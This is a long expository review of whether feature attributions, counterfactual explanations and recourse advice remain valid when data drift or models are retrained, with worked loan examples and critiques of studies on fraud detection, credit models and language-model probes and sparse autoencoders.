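# Validity of explanations of machine learning decisions as guides to action when data and models change

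## What would make an explanation of a decision a reliable guide to action?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a policy or a benefit. Such a model takes in facts about a person, called features, and returns a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The organisation then uses the prediction to decide yes or no. People who are refused usually want to know why, and some laws oblige the organisation to tell them. In the United States, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the refusal, in practice at most four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the rule's legislative history, which includes the hope that applicants will "learn where and how their credit status is deficient".

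People act on the reasons they are given for a decision. An applicant who hears that low savings counted against her will probably start to save and expect the savings to help when she reapplies. They may not help, even if the reason was true when she heard it.

Suppose a lender's model accepts anyone for whom x1 + x2 is at least 10, where x1 is yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars and x2 is savings in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and savings of $2,000, or (5, 2), scores 7 and is refused. The lender correctly tells her that she would have passed with $3,000 more in savings, since (5, 5) scores 10. But if she can save $250 a month, she needs a year to get there, and by then the lender's model, the other applicants and her own circumstances may have changed.

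### Feature scores and counterfactuals

The loan model is simple enough to understand directly, but many models in use are not. For these, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Such an account is faithful when it correctly describes how the model reaches its output. The only completely faithful account of a complicated model may be the full model itself, so most methods describe only how the model behaves close to one person's data.

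Some of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. If the copies vary income and savings directly, LIME returns a slope of about 1 for each feature of the loan model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the gap between the model's average output and its output for this person among the features. Each feature's share, called its Shapley value, is the change in the expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear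 model with independent features, the share is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 6 and savings of 5, for a score of 11. SHAP then gives this applicant's income a share of 5 − 6 = −1 and savings a share of 2 − 5 = −3, which together account for the difference between 11 and the applicant's score of 7.

The lender's remark about $3,000 is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the model's decision. The idea reached lending and similar decisions mainly through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, whose own example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan at £45,000. They treat the search for such a statement as an optimisation problem. Let x be the person's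 data, x′ an altered version of it, f the model, y′ the output she wants, and d a measure of distance. The method looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term grows as the output moves further from its target, and the method raises λ step by step until the output is close enough. Later work mostly treats the same problem as minimising the cost of the change, subject to the constraint that the output is favourable. Both versions keep the model's weights fixed during the search.

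The choice of d matters as well. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread in the data. Suppose the spread is 1 for income and 2 for savings, and our applicant is 3 points short. Covering the gap with savings gives a distance of 3/2 = 1.5, while covering it with income gives 3/1 = 3, so the method recommends saving. If the two spreads were swapped, the method would recommend a raise of $30,000 for the same applicant and model. Barocas and colleagues object to the whole approach on these grounds, because two lenders with different training data can weigh a year in the job against a thousand dollars of pay differently, and neither weighting need reflect how hard the change is for the person who must make it.

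### From explanation to recourse

Wachter and colleagues already wanted explanations to help people act as well as understand. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, made action the whole point. They replaced the distance with a cost that the user specifies, and they limited the search to changes that a person can carry out:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = accept, with a in A(x)

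Here a is the action, written as a list of changes to the features, and A(x) is the set of feasible actions for someone with data x. Without this restriction, the search may return impossible changes, such as lowering one's age or holding half a credit card. The restriction also means that the solver can prove when no feasible action would get a person accepted by the model. When some feasible actions would, the applicant can receive a list of them, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. The loan applicant's flipset might include saving $3,000 more, earning $30,000 more, or both earning $10,000 more and saving $2,000 more.

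Algorithmic recourse is the field concerned with advice on what a person can do to obtain a favourable decision from a model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions that a rejected borrower may ask: why she was refused, and what she can do to get the loan in future. A counterfactual explanation answers the first question, but using it to answer the second requires further assumptions. One is that the model will not change, which is part of Ustun and colleagues' definition of recourse as the ability "to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". They also suggest including flipsets (lists of changes that would reverse the decision) in the notices that American lenders send out, so that people know exactly which changes will get them approved in the future. Flipsets can tell them this only if the model is still the same when they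 return.

### Why the boundary moves

An applicant who follows a lender's advice and reapplies will often be judged by a different model. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, reported that banks update their rules for predicting default every few months, because the population they apply a rule to drifts away from the one used to build it. Barocas and colleagues likewise describe credit models as "routinely retrained", meaning fitted again on new data or the same data, and list the stability of the model among the hidden assumptions of such advice. The line x1 + x2 = 10 is the lender's decision boundary, which separates accepted applicants from rejected ones, and it may well have changed several times by the time an applicant has saved for a year.

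Statisticians classify the changes in data that lead to retraining by what has changed. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, and P(Y|X) is the relation of inputs to outcome, here the chance of repayment at each level of income and savings. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, if the lender advertises to students, more applicants have low incomes, but applicants with a given income and savings are as likely to repay as before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), as when a recession begins and people at (5, 5) who used to repay now default more often. Terminology varies, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives "virtual concept drift" as a common name for a change in the inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) measures covariate shift by how far the inputs must move, at minimum, to turn the old distribution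 into the new one. It measures concept shift by comparing outcomes at the points that this move pairs up.

After concept shift, a lender has to relearn the relation between customers' characteristics and default. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any model that learns from data, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned, and any remedy needs new information about that relation, such as fresh labelled examples. The relation can also change because lenders redefine default. Hand points out that lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting after three months of arrears, and might reasonably prefer four if economic conditions changed. Some past customers would then switch from bad to good without having behaved any differently, and a refitted boundary could move as a result.

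Covariate shift can in principle be harmless. If a model contains every relevant predictor and has the right mathematical form, a change in who applies does not make the fitted rule wrong. Hand adds that it would take a brave person to assert that both conditions hold. Suppose that each extra thousand dollars of savings helps repayment a little less than the one before. A straight boundary fitted mostly to people with small savings will give savings a large weight. If the boundary is refitted after wealthier savers join the pool, the weight drops and the rule perhaps becomes x1 + 0.8·x2 ≥ 10, although the relation between savings and repayment has not changed for anyone. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) isolates such movements in artificial data, where one shift tilts a refitted linear boundary and another moves it sideways without changing its slope.

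The boundary can also move without new data. A lender short of funds may keep the model but raise the pass mark from 10 to 11. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) calls this an operational change, meaning a change to the approval criteria for a model that is already trained. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) stress in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a model's score is separate from the decision based on it. For example, a lender may approve a risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. Refitting a neural network on the same data from a different random starting point can also shift the boundary. Applicants can cause a shift too. Barocas and colleagues imagine borrowers changing their behaviour in large numbers because of the explanations lenders gave them. A change in the data that people cause by responding to a model or its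 explanations is called a performative shift.

With the pass mark at 11, or with savings weighted at 0.8, the applicant who has dutifully reached (5, 5) falls short.

### What an action changes

So far the applicant has moved from (5, 2) to (5, 5) as if she were sliding a counter across a board. People change their features by doing things, and one action can alter several features. To describe this, researchers use a structural causal model: a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved factors. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work with a graph of three variables, in which arrows run from income to savings and from both of these to the loan decision. Adapted to our lender, and supposing that people hold $1,000 more in savings for every $10,000 more that they earn, the equations are:

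| Variable | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | x1 = U1 | Factors outside the model fix income |
| Savings | x2 = x1 + U2 | Savings follow income, plus personal circumstances |
| Decision | accept if x1 + x2 ≥ 10 | The lender's rule |

An intervention sets a variable by an action in the world, which changes the variable's effects but not its causes. Working out what an intervention would do for one person takes three steps. The first is to recover her unobserved factors from her data. At (5, 2) she has U1 = 5 and U2 = 2 − 5 = −3, so she holds $3,000 less than people with her income usually do, perhaps because of high rent. The second is to replace the equation for the variable she acts on with its new value, and the third is to recompute everything downstream. If she gets a raise of $15,000, x1 becomes 6.5, x2 becomes 6.5 − 3 = 3.5, and the total is exactly 10. The raise in the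 flipset was $30,000, twice as much, because the flipset held savings fixed while income rose. If she instead raises her savings to x2 = 5, her income does not change, because savings do not cause income in this graph.

Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual explanation will, in general, produce the feature values it describes only if the changed features have no effects on other features. In the loan example, the advice to save meets this condition, but the advice to earn more does not. The error there was in the applicant's favour, but such errors can also hurt applicants. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who follows the lender's advice to raise her income and is still rejected. She moved to a better-paid job, which reset her length of employment, a feature that the model uses but the explanation never mentioned.

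The graph leaves out repayment, the outcome the lender cares about. A cause variable is a feature that helps bring about the outcome, as a steady income helps a person repay, while an effect variable is a feature that the outcome helps bring about. In the example Ribeiro and colleagues use to introduce LIME, a model predicts flu partly from sneezing, which is an effect of flu. Both kinds of variable can be excellent predictors, and training a model only to predict does not favor either kind.

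### The model that decided, the model that decides next, and the world

An explanation can be right or wrong about the model that made the decision, the model that will make the next one, and the world in which the person acts.

An explanation is faithful if it is correct about the model that made the decision. Faithfulness is the easiest of these to check, because anyone with access to the lender's model can enter (5, 5) and see the output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that this ease distinguishes the causes of a computer system's decision from the causes of natural phenomena, and that the result does not necessarily reveal anything about causal relations outside the system. According to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual describes only the beliefs of the system, "which need not reflect reality", so producing one requires no causal knowledge.

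Advice is valid if the person who follows it is accepted by the model in force when she reapplies. It does not have to explain the earlier decision correctly. Suppose the lender plans to drop savings from its model next year and accept everyone who earns at least $60,000. A loan officer who knows of the plan tells the applicant to raise her income to that level. This is sound advice for next year, although it would be false as an explanation of her refusal, because a $10,000 raise would take her to (6, 3), a score of 9, which the present rule rejects. Knowing the next model is not enough, however, because the applicant also needs to know how her actions will change her features, and that is a fact about the world.

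An applicant can gain acceptance (a favourable prediction) without improvement (a real change in the thing predicted). Suppose the model stays the same and the applicant borrows $3,000 from her brother and pays it into her account. The model has no feature for debts to relatives, so it receives (5, 5) and accepts her. The explanation was faithful and the advice was valid, yet she is if anything less able to repay than before. Conversely, insuring her income against illness would make her a safer borrower, but no version of the lender's model that looks only at income and savings would reflect this.

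A lender that keeps learning from real repayments has some tendency to reward whatever actually helps people repay, if its features capture it, but this is not guaranteed. Counterfactual explanations rest on correlations in the training data, and *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) notes that nothing ensures these correlations match the causal structure that produced the data. Even a causal model goes out of date. Karimi and colleagues' survey describes the usual assumption that the world is stationary, and therefore that an action which would have worked in the past will work now.

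Wachter and colleagues say their proposal can guide behaviour only if the model and its environment vary little over time, or if the lender keeps the model "artificially frozen" for the individual. Freezing ensures that the same model makes the original decision and the next one, which removes a large source of error. Robust recourse instead computes advice that stays valid across a stated range of changes to the model. Neither remedy supplies the missing facts about how a change in one of the applicant's circumstances affects the others. Wachter and colleagues warn that a rise in income from a change of career may alter other variables and undermine the advice, and a frozen model would not help an applicant in that case.

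## Does a faithful explanation stay faithful when the data change?

The lender told the applicant at (5, 2) that $3,000 more in savings would have got her the loan. That statement is about one model and one set of inputs, and later changes in the data cannot make it false, because the same model given the same inputs returns the same score. Drift matters to explanations in two other situations. The lender may keep its model while the mix of applicants changes, so that the explanation method has to work on applicants unlike those it was checked on. Or the lender may replace its model while people still use explanations of the old one, as the applicant does if she saves for a year because of her refusal letter.

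### A fraud detector in four later periods

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested both situations on the IEEE-CIS fraud data, a public set of payment transactions with 376 usable features. Ozechi trained an Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that needs no fraud labels, on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest chronologically into four windows of 59,054 each. An Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives the highest scores to transactions that end up alone after few splits. To explain a score, the ExIFFI method follows the transaction down every tree. At each split, it credits the feature used with the number of training transactions before the split divided by the number on the transaction's side after it. For example, a split that puts the transaction in a group of 2 out of 100 gives its feature a credit of 50, while a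 split down the middle gives 2.

Ozechi first checked what kind of drift the data contained. In each later window, between 54% and 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution from the training period. These differences were small on average. With nearly 60,000 transactions in a window, a significance test can detect minute differences, and the average divergence per feature stayed below 0.002 on a measure that cannot exceed 1. Ozechi detected no change in the relation between features and fraud. A fraud classifier trained on the first period did not do significantly worse later. Another classifier, trained to tell old transactions from new ones, had an accuracy between 0.68 and 0.70 with or without the fraud labels, which should have helped if the relation had changed. The data therefore showed covariate shift without detected concept shift.

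The test of faithfulness was an intervention on the data. Ozechi took the five features that ExIFFI ranked highest for a transaction, replaced their values with the medians of the training period, and ran the detector again on the altered transaction x′. The measure is the relative change in the score:

|score(x′) − score(x)| / |score(x)|

If the five features drive the score, replacing them should change it noticeably. Replacing them changed it by only about 3%, but replacing features chosen at random changed it far less. ExIFFI's choice had 23.8 times the effect of a random choice when one feature was replaced, and 12.2 times when 20 were replaced.

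For the original detector, the effect of the top five features fell from 0.0349 in the first window to 0.0317 in the fourth, a loss of 9.1%. Ozechi also trained four more detectors, each on the data of one window, and ran the same test on all of them:

| Detector's training data | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60% of transactions | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 |
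| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 |

Ozechi concludes that faithfulness declines under drift even when the model stays fixed, but the table makes this doubtful. If distance from the training data caused the decline, explanations of the detector trained on window 4 should be most faithful on window 4, but they are least faithful there. The detector trained on window 2 also scores worst on its own window. All five detectors score best on window 1, whatever their training data, so faithfulness seems to depend more on the window than on the model's age.

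The measure itself may account for part of the decline. It replaces a transaction's leading features with medians from the first 60% of the data, so a transaction whose leading features are already near those medians will barely change, however well the explanation picked them. If later transactions are closer to or farther from the old medians, the measure will change even if the explanations are just as good. The tables also have no error bars, and the experiment covers only one dataset, one detector and one explanation method. The 9% decline is a reason to repeat the test elsewhere, but it can hardly be taken as a general rate at which explanations decay.

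Ozechi also argues that organisations should monitor explanations separately, because ordinary performance figures will not reveal a loss of faithfulness. That may be true in general, but here the original detector's area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of performance on rare events, fell by 46% over the same four windows. Anyone monitoring the detector would have had cause for alarm long before the faithfulness of the explanations had fallen by 9%.

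### An old explanation and a new model

Ozechi also tested old explanations on a replacement detector, which is more relevant to the applicant with the year-old letter. The original detector's explanations supplied the five features, and a newer detector supplied the scores. Replacing those features moved the newer detector's score 72% to 77% as much as replacing the features in its own fresh explanation, and still had about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing randomly chosen features. The shortfall did not widen from the first window to the fourth, and Ozechi describes it as a fixed loss from using an older explanation.

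The loss of faithfulness appears in full at the first window and never grows, so it may have little to do with drift. Isolation Forests are random, so two of them trained on identical data will split on different features and yield somewhat different explanations. Ozechi does not report how well explanations transfer between two such forests, so we can't tell how much of the one-quarter loss comes from new data and how much from using a different forest. The replacement detectors also shared much of their training data with the original. The methods section describes detectors retrained on one window each, but for this comparison Ozechi used detectors retrained on all the data so far. The original training set made up 86% of the first replacement's data and 60% of the last one's. A lender that discards old records or switches to another type of model would be making a bigger change than any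 in this experiment.

The result does suggest that the important features can stay largely the same after retraining, but the test does not cover how much an applicant would need to change them. If the lender gives savings a little less weight, low savings still count against the applicant, but $3,000 more no longer gets her the loan. In the fraud data, the top five features held only 17% to 18% of the total importance, which was spread over the equivalent of more than 200 features. A refusal notice with at most four reasons would have left out over four-fifths of such an explanation.

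### Why a stable ranking is not a faithful one

Ranking the features in each period and checking whether the order changes is easier than running interventions like Ozechi's. In the fraud data, the order changed little, with the original detector's rankings in neighbouring windows correlating at 0.81 to 0.83, but the measured faithfulness fell each time.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, studied such rankings on data that they disturbed on purpose. They trained random forests and XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees in different ways, and ranked the features with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. (They avoided LIME because its scores can vary between runs even without drift.) One kind of disturbance added Gaussian noise, random values centred on zero. The other, which they call uniform noise, multiplied values by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and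 pushed them in one direction, hard enough to damage the model. Their measure of performance is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, given here as a percentage. Some of their results, with the AUC on undisturbed data first:

| Data and model | Noise | AUC | Top five features still in top five | Still in same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
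| Synthetic, random forest | Gaussian | 94.7 → 84.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Consumer spending, XGBoost | Uniform | 85.4 → 79.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Crime by community, XGBoost | Uniform | 89.4 → 81.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Synthetic, XGBoost | Uniform | 96.0 → 92.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Criminal defendants, random forest | Uniform | 70.8 → 70.7 | 5 | 3 |
| German credit, random forest | Gaussian | 75.7 → 75.7 | 5 | 5 |

Zafar and colleagues stress that attributions can look stable while a model collapses, as in the first two rows, but those rows are exceptions. In the six other runs where the AUC fell by more than three points, the order of the top five features changed. With Gaussian noise, the same five features stayed on top in nine of ten runs, but in eight of the ten the AUC fell by less than 1.3 points, so there was no collapse to detect. In the run on criminal defendants, the ranking changed with almost no loss of performance.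 Used as an alarm for drift, the ranking can therefore produce both missed and false alarms. A couple of entries in the full results cannot be right as printed, such as 33% agreement over five positions, where only multiples of 20% are possible. The combined monitoring system that Zafar and colleagues propose instead raised an alert in all 22 runs, including the German credit run where the AUC did not change, so these experiments cannot show whether it distinguishes harmful drift from harmless drift.

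Zafar and colleagues' most worrying case uses records of criminal defendants, with a random forest that predicts reoffending. When they strongly shifted age and race, the false alarm rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other. The TreeSHAP explanations stayed largely the same, and age was not among the top five features before or after. They describe this as a blind spot for fairness audits, and it is one for an auditor who looks only at attributions. But whether a prediction is a false alarm depends on what the defendant later did, and SHAP values contain no information about that. The attributions could therefore be perfectly faithful to the forest and still not reveal the harm. Zafar and colleagues did not test whether the attributions were faithful; they assumed that TreeSHAP remains correct about the current model.

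Explanations were even steadier on lending data. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained an XGBoost model on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 and ranked its 18 features by their average SHAP values in 2017 and in 2018. The two rankings correlated at 0.996, which means that only two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places. Yet the share of available credit that borrowers were using had changed substantially. Its population stability index, which compares the share of borrowers in each band of values with the share in the training data, rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. Credit analysts commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift.

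The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tiwari compared the 2017 and 2018 rankings with each other but measured the drift of both years against 2007 to 2016. The feature that drifted most was also not among the five most important. And the model was the same in both years, so its trees relied on the same features. Tiwari claims only stability and did not test faithfulness.

The loan example shows that an explanation can be faithful without being stable. Against an average income of 6, the applicant's SHAP shares were −1 for income and −3 for savings. If richer people start to apply, the average income rises to 9, and the lender updates the average that SHAP uses, income gets 5 − 9 = −4 and savings still get −3. The ranking has flipped, although the model and the applicant are the same and both explanations are correct relative to their own averages. An explanation can also be stable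 without being faithful. Software that printed "savings, then income" for every applicant would never change its ranking, even if the lender switched to a model that ignores savings.

A ranking also omits the sizes of the effects. The rankings in *FMMO* and *CredWise* are averages over everyone in the data, so they can stay the same while the explanations for individual people change. Concept shift is even harder to detect by comparing rankings. When a recession raises defaults, the lender's unchanged model keeps accepting the same people for the same reasons, and its explanations stay stable and faithful.

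In an apparent counterexample from gene-expression data, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* that unstable features were a warning sign of model failure. The correlation between their main feature and the target went from −0.47 on day 2 of an experiment to zero on day 7, and models trained on day 2 failed on day 7. But they computed this correlation from the outcomes, whereas SHAP values for a fixed lending model involve no outcomes, so stable SHAP values cannot offer the same reassurance.

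### Explanations of language models

An explanation of a lender's model can list the model's named inputs. A language model, however, turns text into activations, thousands of internal numbers without names. Researchers often explain it by fitting a simpler model that reproduces those numbers or extracts information from them. Because they fit the simpler model on a particular collection of text, it may describe the language model poorly on other kinds of text.

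Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied small models trained to supply the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. When they compressed the vectors that determine the model's attention to only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model made more errors. The compression had apparently kept coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer ones that mattered only on harder strings. Anyone using the simplified model to predict the original's performance on new patterns would have been too pessimistic. Another simplification, which made the model attend to exactly one earlier bracket, did slightly better than the original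 on deeply nested strings, so predictions based on it would have been too optimistic. Friedman and colleagues also found a similar gap between simplified and original models when models trained on Java code were tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not when they were tested on more deeply nested Java.

Much of the later work concerns sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for a recognisable concept and will therefore remain reliable on unfamiliar text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this by training classifiers on dictionary entries and comparing them with plain logistic regression on the raw activations. On eight datasets whose test examples they had shifted, for instance by translating them, the plain method generalised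 better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The eight entries that best separated the training examples included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant entry slightly improved the result on the shifted data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that some entries for whether a question is answerable transferred well, but that the usual way of choosing entries on familiar data could miss them. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), however, reports that dictionary features beat the original embeddings on shifted images.

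Even if a dictionary entry classifies text well, the model may not use it. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to Ozechi's. They removed the 32 leading entries and measured how far the model's output dropped on newer web text, financial filings and prompts that provoke false answers. They then repeated the test with the dictionary adapted to the new text. For GPT-2 on the provoking prompts, the normalised drop rose from 0.74 to 0.96 with one type of dictionary. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. These comparisons show how much adapting a dictionary helps on shifted text, but not how much worse an unadapted dictionary does there than on familiar text.

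The method of Lim and colleagues also separates stability from faithfulness unusually cleanly, because the adaptation leaves the encoder unchanged. The same entries become active with the same strength before and after, and only the direction that each entry contributes to the output changes. In one example, GPT-2 predicts the word "American". The three leading entries in the old dictionary pushed away from nationality words on balance, with a score of −0.55, while the same three in the adapted dictionary pushed towards them, with a score of +1.39. This is a single chosen prompt, but a list of active entries would have been identical in both cases. Rotating the dictionary to line up exactly with the directions most active in the new text, with no other change, lowered the measure of faithfulness from 0.74 to 0.44. It rose to 0.96 only after Lim and colleagues also refitted the entries.

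A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations, such as whether the model's answer is likely to be correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 such probes and tested them on data progressively less like their training data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, one of the best probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.63 on short answers from familiar datasets. It scored 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. For long answers, the same probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, although part of that drop depended on how the researchers graded correctness. The probability that the model assigns to its answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 on short answers throughout.

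Stacey and colleagues found that new probes trained on each kind of data still worked. The activations still held information about correctness, but the relation between activations and correctness had changed. The change in the text had caused a concept shift for the probe, even though the language model was the same. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) proposes one mechanism. When a model packs more concepts into its activations than they have dimensions, a straight boundary between concepts can become curved in the activation space. A linear probe may still work until known concepts appear in a new combination.

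Smaller changes in the data do less damage. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for detecting when a model confuses which items belong together kept an average advantage of 0.10 over the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interfering material was changed, one at a time. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long documents and conversations of many turns.

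Replacing the language model can affect a probe less than replacing the text. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. The probes were then applied unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. In the successors, the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by no more than 0.027 on the prompts used to develop them. A probe responds only to changes along its own direction, so activations can shift a lot at right angles to that direction without affecting its output.

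This tolerance is limited and depends on the tool. Tsatsos describes earlier experiments in which a dictionary from one base model worked almost as well on that model's chat version as a dictionary made for the chat version, while a dictionary from another base model fitted its chat version poorly. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the old entries remain relevant after further training but become active in different patterns, so a researcher's label for an entry in the old model may mislead in the new one.

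When Tsatsos kept the same base models but switched to a different set of prompts, the AUC dropped from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. The cut-off score, which any yes-or-no decision depends on, transferred even less well. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the new one.

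## Can feature scores tell a person what to change?

Suppose nothing drifts and the lender never retrains its model. A second applicant earns $80,000 a year and has $1,000 in savings, so she is at (8, 1) with a score of 9, and the lender refuses her. The average applicant is still at (6, 5), so SHAP gives her income a share of 8 − 6 = +2 and her savings a share of 1 − 5 = −4. Both shares are correct. A refusal notice based on them would name her savings and leave out her income, which counted in her favour. Yet either a $10,000 raise or another $1,000 in savings would get her the loan. SHAP compares her with the average applicant, but she needs to know which changes would bring her to the boundary.

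The opposite error is to name a feature that cannot help. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives a small table of 160 borrowers for which the most accurate model approves people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000 and refuses everyone else. The model approves a quarter of the borrowers, so its average output is 0.25, but its output for a woman over 60 with savings below 60,000 is 0. Learning either her age or her savings is enough to bring the expected output down to 0, so whichever is learned first accounts for the whole drop. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each feature a score of −0.125. The equal scores correctly reflect how the model treats the two features, but saving more would not get her approved, because the model refuses everyone over 60.

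### When no score can point the right way

A better method might avoid these problems with SHAP, but Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, no attribution method can have both of two properties that an applicant might reasonably want.

They treat an attribution φ(x), with its one number per feature, as an arrow that starts at the person's data x. The person can move at most a distance δ. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its arrow points towards a favourable decision whenever one is within reach:

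φ(x) = α · (y − x), for some α > 0 and some reachable y with a favourable decision

The length of the arrow does not matter, and if nothing favourable is within reach, the arrow may point anywhere. The second property is continuity, which Fokkema and colleagues also call robustness. It means that a small change in x produces only a small change in φ(x), so people with nearly the same data get nearly the same explanation. The theorem states that for any δ above zero there is a continuous model f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. It requires three mild conditions. Whether the person is satisfied must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, some change of output must make a dissatisfied person satisfied, and there must be a line longer than δ along which people can move freely.

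A continuous feature score can't always show a person which way to move, even when the model uses only one feature. Suppose a model accepts anyone with x² ≥ 1, a person can change x by at most 1, and the sign of the score gives the direction to move. Someone at −0.1 can reach −1 but not 1, so the score there must be negative. Someone at 0.1 can reach only 1, so the score there must be positive. The same holds arbitrarily close to zero on each side, so a continuous score must equal zero at x = 0. A person at that point could be accepted by moving to either −1 or 1, but a score of zero gives no direction.

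Van Erven could not work out why the Dutch railways kept rejecting his photo for a transport card, and this frustration suggested the paper's main illustration. In it, a photo checker squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and the background, and accepts the photo if the result is large enough. A person who is slightly lighter than the background should therefore be made lighter still, and one who is slightly darker should be made darker. For a photo with no contrast at all, methods based on the model's slope gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and LIME, run with the person's pixels marked, gave every pixel the same large positive score. Changing the brightness of every pixel equally does not change the contrast, so none of these maps would have helped him.

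Counterfactual explanations lack continuity instead. Suppose a model with two features accepts everyone outside a circle. If someone is just right of the centre, the nearest accepted point is on the right-hand edge, and if they are just left of it, the nearest is on the left-hand edge. Either piece of advice would work, but an applicant whose data shift slightly between two letters could be told to move in opposite directions by the same model. The theorem covers only such changes in the input to a fixed model f, so it does not apply to changes in advice caused by retraining.

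The impossibility result also does not apply to every model. Under the lender's rule x1 + x2 ≥ 10, an arrow pointing equally towards more income and more savings works for every refused applicant within reach of the boundary. More generally, suppose people can change their features freely and the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it. Each refused person then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly as her features change. The accepted region in the x² example is not convex, because it consists of two separate pieces. For models of one feature, Fokkema and colleagues show that, leaving aside anyone already satisfied, a suitable score exists exactly when everyone who has recourse can be assigned a direction that works for them, left or right, without the two groups touching.

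Many practical models fail such conditions, and adding a single squared term to a linear model can be enough to cause this. The theorem proves that bad cases exist, but not how many applicants they affect. The points with no unique nearest counterfactual usually form a negligible set, although many people may be close to it. Where the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up continuity. That seems right for someone who wants to act, because advice can work even if it differs from a neighbour's, while an arrow of length zero gives no direction to move in. They also suggest reporting all the directions that work, much as a flipset does, so that the person at zero would learn she can move either way.

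### The same score for opposite models

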